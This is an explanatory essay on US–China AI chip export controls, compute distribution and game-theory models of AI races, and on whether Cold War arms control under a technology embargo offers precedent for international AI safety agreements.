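# The US–China contest over AI chips and the case for international AI safety governance

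## Chips, export controls and the two claims

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and since 2022 much of their rivalry has been over the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States bans or requires licences for the sale to Chinese buyers of the best chips and the machines that make them. China has responded with its own restrictions and is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Researchers and officials in both countries also worry that advanced AI could do severe harm through misuse, accident or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. AI safety governance refers to the rules, institutions and channels meant to prevent such harm. Commentators disagree about whether the chip dispute makes an international agreement on AI safety more or less likely.

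### Compute and its suppliers

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. To train a frontier model, one among the most capable at a given time, a developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together for weeks. The developer needs more chips to serve the finished model to customers and to run the experiments that lead to the next one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

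The supply chain for these chips depends on one or a few companies at almost every step. Nvidia, a US company, designed the chips that provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Most of these companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC and the memory makers need to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

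Because only one company makes these machines, a buyer blocked by an export ban cannot get them elsewhere. The US also claims authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so it can restrict whom TSMC supplies. The concentration of supply also matters for verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. AI chips are expensive physical goods from few suppliers, so a government has some hope of counting large stocks of them.

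Huawei best illustrates the effect of US export controls. After the controls restricted its access to TSMC, it turned to SMIC, China's main chip foundry, which has no ASML extreme ultraviolet machines. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the market commentator Heffernan cites a think-tank estimate that about 26% of the chips from SMIC's most advanced production process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute, and suggests the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

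### The US controls of October 2022 and October 2023

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office in charge of these controls, restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. Applications to ship equipment to a Chinese-owned factory for advanced chips faced a "presumption of denial", and US citizens and companies needed a licence even to help such a factory.

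In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said China uses such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and run autonomous weapons systems. It also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses. The controls were also meant to preserve the US lead in technology. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had called on the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) recorded that the bureau itself linked the new rules to that remark. In negotiations, the United States could in principle lift a control meant to keep chips out of weapons in return for a credible promise about how the buyer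 will use them. Such a promise would not be enough if the control is meant to preserve a lead, because civilian progress in China shrinks the lead too.

A chip that trains a chatbot can also train a targeting system, so US export controls are based on the chip's capability. A performance threshold is a number above which a chip needs a licence. The US measure, total processing performance, multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, exactly the 2022 limit. The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it could also exchange data with other hardware at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

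That condition was a loophole. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia slowed the connections on its two restricted chips, left them otherwise nearly unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole a year later. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that connection speed no longer counted, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also introduced a threshold for performance density, which is the chip's score divided by its area. Without one, a designer could split a large chip into two small ones that each fall under the limit. A chip that scores 2,400 on an area of 400 square millimetres has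 a density of 6, above the new limit of 5.92, so it needs a licence even though its score is half the 4,800 threshold. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quoted the official reason, that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

The 2023 rule also required firms headquartered in China to have a licence for these chips anywhere in the world. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that Chinese firms might otherwise set up data centres in other countries and train their models there. But Chinese companies could still use remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre abroad that somebody else owns. The US government asked for comments on this gap in 2023 and was still writing rules about it in 2026.

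How much a threshold restricts exports depends on where officials set it. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025 with the best one it could export. The top chip was 3.54 times as powerful under the 2022 criteria and 23.6 times as powerful under the stricter criteria in force in 2025. The ratio returned to 3.54 that December, when Washington decided to allow sales of a better chip, the H200. These figures compare single chips, and a buyer can make up some of the difference by linking more of them.

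### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI published those shares on 27 October 2026, using customs records and production data. The gap has widened. The US share of new compute was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same data.

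These figures show where chips ended up, but China's actual position is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 (one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022). The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of China's compute, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Two writers, working separately and using different methods, both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but they are confident in that number only to within a factor of ten. An arms control negotiator would find this discouraging, because the US government has spent years trying to restrict these chips and outside analysts still cannot say precisely how many China has.

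China trails the US by much less in AI models than in chips. Chinese language models have been seven months behind US ones on average, according to TIME. A shortage of chips has slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them from competing, and both claims below depend on this.

### The two claims

The first claim, which can be called the opportunity claim, is that escalation over chips helps the cause of AI safety governance. The argument starts from how close the race is. A country ten years ahead could stop to test its systems thoroughly and remain ahead, but a country seven months ahead loses a good part of its lead with every pause. Its rival, trying to catch up, is no more willing to pause, so both skimp on testing. Yet a model that escapes human control, or helps a terrorist make a pathogen, endangers the country that built it as well as everyone else. Each new round of restrictions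 and subsidies makes the race faster and more expensive, and so increases what both governments would save by agreeing on limits.

Advocates also argue that trade talks give officials a chance to raise AI safety, because even governments that don't want to discuss it have to discuss tariffs and chips. The trade truce, which began in 2025 and suspends some tariffs and export restrictions, needs repeated meetings to survive. Export controls also give Washington something to bargain with, since it could offer chips in return for safety commitments. This tactic, in which agreement on one issue depends on concessions on another, is known as linkage. Beijing could offer access to its market. Its regulators have reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, as Heffernan notes, and Nvidia would like those customers back.

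Access to American chips loses value as a bargaining tool as China learns to manage without it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how often programmers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The effect is small, and the comparison cannot rule out other causes that fell in the same weeks. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 towards methods that save compute. But Huawei's output is tiny, which suggests that access to Nvidia's chips will be worth a good deal to Beijing for some years.

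The rival view, the obstacle claim, is that the same escalation destroys the conditions for an agreement. If leaders believe that AI will determine their country's economic and military standing, they will see every safety limit as giving up part of their lead. A country that wants "as large of a lead as possible" will never consider its lead big enough to give some of it up. China has the opposite problem, because it has about a tenth of the world's compute and a freeze at present levels would make that disadvantage permanent.

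The proposals themselves then become suspect. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Beijing may see a US proposal to cap the compute in a training run as export controls in disguise, and Chinese calls for cooperation also meet suspicion abroad. After Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", *The battle for AI hegemony*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, opened with the question of whether this was a declaration of war.

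In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security set out what happens when a foreign government holds up US checks on how a buyer uses controlled goods. The buyer goes on a watch list after 60 days and can go on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, after another 60. A Chinese official who receives an American request to inspect a data centre, whatever its purpose, therefore has reason to think of this procedure first.

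The obstacle claim also applies to domestic politics. Companies that dislike a testing requirement can warn that it will let the other country win, and legislators who fear that country will find the warning hard to dismiss. A government that has not imposed binding rules on its own companies then has little it can promise other governments.

### What it means to "create a case"

Both sides of this dispute accept that an unregulated race is dangerous and that escalation makes it more so. They disagree partly because the claim that the chip contest "creates a case" for cooperation is ambiguous. It can mean that the contest gives governments a good reason to cooperate or that it makes them more likely to do so.

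A chip ban can strengthen the case for a testing pact while making one less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of an AI disaster is 1% when companies in both countries test their models fully and 5% when they rush. If a new ban makes them rush, a pact that restored full testing would cut the risk by four percentage points, so both governments would have a strong reason to sign one. But the pact would require foreign inspectors in data centres, and after the ban neither government would allow them in.

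The argument about rising danger, then, concerns only the reasons for an agreement. The arguments about diplomatic channels and bargaining material concern how likely an agreement is, as does nearly all of the obstacle claim. Proof that racing is dangerous would not refute the obstacle claim, because the people who make it already believe racing is dangerous. An episode in which economic pressure led to an agreement would be real evidence against their claim.

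### From a talking channel to a treaty

It also matters what sort of agreement is in question. The possibilities run from talks that commit nobody to a treaty with inspectors.

| Outcome | What the two governments do | What each must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Talking channel | Officials meet regularly about AI risks. An incident channel adds an agreed line for telling each other about dangerous AI events. | Whatever it chooses to say |
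| Joint statement | They endorse a common principle, with no means of enforcement. | Nothing beyond the text |
| Shared testing | Technical bodies exchange methods and results, or run the same safety tests on models in both countries. | Test results, perhaps access to models |
| Matching domestic rules | Each binds its own companies to an agreed standard. | Enough about enforcement for the other to believe it |
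| Binding treaty | Both accept legal limits on AI development, with verification and penalties. | Where large groups of chips are and what they are doing |

There is already some groundwork for the more demanding outcomes. Several governments impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, as Epoch AI notes, so matching rules would not need a new unit of measurement. Epoch AI also estimates that five US companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have far fewer owners to check than if it were widely spread.

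Rivalry need not affect all five outcomes in the same way. An incident channel requires little of either side and gives away no advantage, and two governments may want one precisely because they distrust each other. It also fits a policy of separate tracks, which keeps chip controls out of safety talks so that neither depends on the other. A treaty would require each side to expose the data centres it regards as the source of its power and to accept limits on what it does there. A government may well demand chips, or an end to controls, in return for such a large concession.

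## When a race makes agreement worthwhile and when it blocks it

Two governments can both want an agreement on AI safety and still fail to reach one, because each has to choose a policy before it knows what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this. Its models leave out most of politics and cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will decide, but they show which facts would make a dangerous race easier or harder to stop.

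### Security dilemma, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Two states can fall into a security dilemma even if neither wants a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Data centres make the two hard to tell apart because they look much the same from outside whatever their chips are running.

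Whether two states that fear each other can cooperate depends on what each would gain by breaking a deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

The stag hunt, which comes from a parable by Rousseau, is more hopeful. Hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to stay wants to stay too, so the hunt fails only if the hunters doubt one another.

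### The same choice in numbers

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival restrains and 0 if it races, so its expected value is 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if it races, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3, so in this stag hunt a government should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

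If mutual racing becomes more dangerous and pays only 1, racing is worth 1 + 2p and the threshold falls to 1/2. A government needs less trust in its rival because the alternative to cooperation has become worse. The opportunity claim relies on this effect.

Now suppose mutual racing is again worth 2, but the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, perhaps because leaders have come to think that the winner will dominate the world economy. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p. Restraint would be worth as much only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so racing is the better choice at any level of confidence. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, as the obstacle claim implies.

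Escalation over chips can change both payoffs at once. If mutual racing pays 1 and racing alone pays 3.5, the threshold returns to 2/3, and the extra danger has not made cooperation any easier. Escalation can also lower p. A government that puts its rival's chance of restraint at 70% will hold back under the original payoffs. If a new chip ban cuts the threshold to 50% but cuts that government's confidence to 40%, it will race. Both effects are therefore possible, and only evidence about real governments can show which is larger.

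### How much danger is enough

Besides lowering the threshold, danger can make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. In the original example, this happens if mutual racing is worth −1, which is worse than being left behind.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a way to estimate where that point lies. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

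The formulas imply that two evenly matched states, facing a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, will both race if the harm from catastrophe is below about 0.8. Above about 2.2, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds drop to about 0.2 and 1.2. Leaders who think second place means subordination will therefore accept greater risks than leaders who see losing as less serious.

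The model also shows that when rivals are unequal, the leader can pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. China, with about a tenth of the world's compute, could be that laggard. The model leaves out verification and domestic politics. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

It also assumes that the two states choose only once, whereas real rivals can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only "pacing", in which the leader stops to let safety knowledge catch up, is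 stable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels either can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other.

In an invented example, advancing together at full speed raises both companies' profits by about 10% a year, and safety advances half as fast. The companies then earn more by pacing together than by racing together if the race carries a yearly disaster risk above 5%. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in this model it does not by itself rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government also cares about power, and a threat to profits may not restrain it.

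### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the best-known account of why racers skimp on safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

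Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's perfectly safe AI no better than a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill counts relative to taking risks with safety.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. To overtake the leader, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3, a 60% chance of a success that the laggard values at 0.5, so the laggard has no reason to cut its safety to win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance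 of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, even though neither team's capability has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. With two teams and µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 19% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 23% | 42% |

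Enmity between teams raises the risk, and, more surprisingly, so can knowledge of each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. Teams that know both capabilities cut safety whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But in some cases this knowledge lowers the risk. When skill counts for little and enmity is moderate (µ and e both at 0.5), the risk is 78% for teams that know only their own capability and 67% for teams that know both.

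Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy hinders trust and so makes agreements harder to reach, though the table might seem to support secrecy between Washington and Beijing. The researchers would rather reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

### Knowing a rival's progress

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In highly decisive races between hostile states, they too find that knowing the rival's capability adds to the danger. In less decisive races this knowledge reduces the danger, because a close rival gains little by cutting corners on safety. In their main illustration, the effect reverses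 roughly where a performance lead of 0.1, a tenth of the performance given up for complete safety, wins 65% of the time.

They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes successive AI models. In 1939 and 1940, by contrast, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries kept publishing their results.

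Ignorance of a rival's position can also be harmful. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, where the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed how close the two countries were and set off a sprint. The researchers chose both cases to illustrate their model, so neither can serve as a test of it.

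Fudenberg and Koh favor openness more firmly. When companies can hide their best systems for a time before releasing them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The 2013 model reaches a different conclusion because its teams choose their safety level once, so the information tells them only how close the race is. Companies that can respond to each other can use the information to decide when to stop pacing, and the threat of that response discourages cheating. Publishing the state of each country's AI could therefore be risky without an agreement but necessary within one.

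### Monitoring and secrecy

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom limit their arms mainly because monitoring an agreement exposes things they would rather hide. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but an adversary may also learn from what they see where to strike or how strong the defences are. A deal is possible only if some form of monitoring can catch cheating without revealing more than the inspected state can safely show. Coe and Vaynman find that this condition was often not met in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

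With AI, the difficulty of verifying an agreement without exposing secrets depends on what the agreement limits. Counting the chips in a building reveals little beyond the facility's size and location. To confirm that those chips are not training a forbidden model, inspectors might need to see software, training records or the model itself, which are the secrets a spy would most want. Proposals to use the chips themselves to verify limits aim to reduce what inspectors have to see.

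Rivalry makes an agreement harder to reach because a suspicious government insists on closer inspection, while a government that feels threatened accepts less of it.

### Three arguments against racing

Three recent works argue against treating AI as a race, and each disputes a different part of the payoffs. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) say that the United States and China are in a stag hunt. They point out that AI is not a prize only one country can hold, since anyone can download and run DeepSeek's openly released models. The "stag" is partly the commercial gain from developing AI together and partly avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict.

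This does not establish that the game is a stag hunt, because cooperation beats mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma too. Babic and Wong would need to show that when one country cooperates, the other does better by cooperating than by racing. That is plausible for preventing accidents, because neither country gains when the other misreads an AI failure as an attack. It is much less obvious for a limit on the most powerful models, because a country that cheats might pull ahead.

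In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety rules to move faster. The sacrifice makes sense only if the lead it produces lasts, the rules would have slowed developers appreciably, and being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri's best evidence is about how long leads last. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare competing models' answers, the top US model's advantage over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are old, but the seven-month average lag that TIME reports also suggests a short lead. Abiri's case that good regulation can speed up innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules.

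Abiri also documents how talk of a race affects politics. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept strict controls on content. Internationally, each government avoids binding limits for fear that they will restrain it more than its rival. Abiri thinks all this is a mistake, but the behavior described supports the claim that a race is an obstacle to agreement.

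Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, focus on how bad mutual racing could be. A country might lose the race, the race might provoke a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. A government that believed its rival was about to obtain superintelligence might attack first, fearing a sudden shift in power. They concede that two nuclear-armed states would have strong reasons not to attack. Loss of control would harm the winner as well as the loser, so that risk weakens the case for trying to win.

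Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could start a race by insisting that one is already under way. They are also unsure whether governments would accept the monitoring that a limit on AI development would need. They find joint safety research more promising, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

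### A lead as a safety margin

Defenders of racing can reasonably reply that a secure lead gives a country time to work on safety. In a 2024 version of this argument, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner says that a country with a "healthy lead" can use some of it to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The race model supports part of this argument, since a leader's safety level rises with its lead, and a leader level with its rival can take almost no precautions without falling behind. If the argument is right, export controls are themselves a safety policy, and giving up an advantage in chips in return for promises could make everyone less safe.

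Under the same formula, chip controls could widen the lead and still make the world more dangerous. If they widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

A very hostile laggard may also respond to a wide gap by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on risky technology races from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others that found a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

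A leader might not spend its lead on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms. A leader could instead use its advantage to strike a bargain earlier. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by leaving.

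Much of the dispute is about how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly, a seven-month lead could decide the contest and also give the leader time to pause for safety work. If rivals can copy each advance, as Abiri expects, the lead offers little dominance and little time for that work. People who disagree about this will disagree about chip controls even if they share a fear of disaster.

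### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play the roles and can argue, bargain and cheat, whereas in a formal model the researcher decides what the players want. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The usual version has four teams, two playing states such as the United States and China and two playing technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies without knowing what the others are choosing. It may keep some of its moves secret even afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were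 training to do so.

In the games, good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. But cooperation was hard to achieve and usually happened only when governments imposed it on companies. Deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most frequent events. Races often ended in American and Chinese blocs, with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

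In the simulation games, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and they made the simulated world less stable. This finding is the closest to the present dispute and gives some support to the claim that rivalry is an obstacle to agreement. Players also reached international agreements, so rivalry did not make them impossible. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depended on a prior promise that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy.

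These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and one purpose of the exercise was to teach players about catastrophic risk. Players also face no real consequences for a bad decision, such as punishment by voters, and no lobbying from companies with real money at stake.

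An exercise like Intelligence Rising can reveal moves that a model's designer never considered, but it cannot show how likely they are. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 took place in the United Kingdom and none in China, so most of the people playing Chinese leaders were probably guessing at how such leaders think. The games also did not test whether chip controls help or hurt cooperation, which would require many games that differ only in whether the controls exist.

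## Cold War arms control under a technology embargo

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first major arms control agreements while Washington and its allies were refusing to sell Moscow advanced technology. People who think the chip dispute leaves room for an AI safety agreement often point to this period. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, note that the superpowers competed for nuclear dominance and for foreign buyers of their reactors while signing treaties and setting up hotlines. They recommend that Washington combine competition and cooperation with Beijing in the same way. The Cold War agreements support their argument if they were possible despite the embargo, but that would not be enough to support the opportunity claim, which is that escalation helps bring agreements about.

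### The Western embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 with the United States and six West European countries as members. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953. No treaty bound the members, and they kept their decisions secret. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes CoCom's three lists, which covered munitions, nuclear materials, and civilian goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell an embargoed item to a communist country.

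CoCom's civilian list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank to 118 by 1958, rose to 161 in 1965, and stayed near 150 through the 1970s. The value of exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up 63% of the total. CoCom turned down 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31.

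Chips were already a strategic concern. In early 1972 Britain and France wanted to help Poland mass-produce integrated circuits, officially for televisions, calculators and small computers. In *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe*, Samuels told President Nixon that such circuits explained much of the superiority of US strategic weapons. The Soviet bloc was at least five years behind in mass-producing them.

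Nixon dropped the US objection on 29 March, two months before going to Moscow to sign the SALT agreements. Kissinger, the national security adviser, told the French foreign minister that Poland must first promise to use the circuits peacefully and not to pass on the technology (Kissinger, 1972, *Letter From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). He also asked France to keep denying chip-making equipment to other communist countries.

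Washington kept the embargo even as relations improved. Johnson (1973) reported to Nixon in *Study of the COCOM System* that US agencies agreed CoCom was effective and rejected abolishing it. In June 1973 Nixon decided to keep supporting CoCom "in its present form", according to *COCOM*, the directive Kissinger (1973) sent to the agencies.

### The hotline and the test ban

Washington and Moscow had both suggested a direct line between their leaders before October 1962, when the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to war. The Soviet proposal was part of a plan for complete disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. In December 1962 the United States proposed that the two sides take up such measures individually, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed the hotline agreement on 20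 June 1963.

The United States and the Soviet Union each had to keep the hotline working on their own territory and deliver messages promptly to their leader. Neither needed inspectors, since either could test the line by using it. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Washington used it to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

The US–Soviet hotline is the closest Cold War precedent for an AI incident channel, and it proved durable. The two governments negotiated an upgrade between August 1983 and July 1984, even though Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles during that time.

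The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been rising since 1954, when an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew later died. Burr and Montford (2003) use declassified documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* to show that President Kennedy also hoped a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. Soviet leaders were more worried about West Germany getting the bomb.

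The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It first discussed 20 visits a year, later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare.

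The treaty did not need inspectors because it excluded underground tests, and each side could detect other tests from outside the rival's territory. After five years of deadlock, the final talks took 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev had also sought a non-aggression pact between the two blocs, but the American and British negotiators gave the idea only nominal support, and he signed without it.

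The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers made underground tests routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for them to keep developing weapons. Negotiators on AI could face a similar choice, since the limits that are easiest to check may not cover the most dangerous work.

### The agreements of 1972

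The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969. By then the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in land-based missiles, and both countries were considering expensive defences against them. Each side knew that if it built a defence, the other would probably add missiles to overwhelm it. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, which they reduced to one site in 1974. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

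The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with SALT I mainly with satellites. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries went on to add thousands of warheads to their arsenals.

The embargo protected the American advantage in the quality of weapons electronics, which SALT I did not limit. Nixon could therefore accept equal limits on missile defences, and even a larger Soviet force of launchers, without giving up that advantage. A limit on AI training would be harder to separate from export controls, because the treaty would probably measure compute, which the United States already withholds from China.

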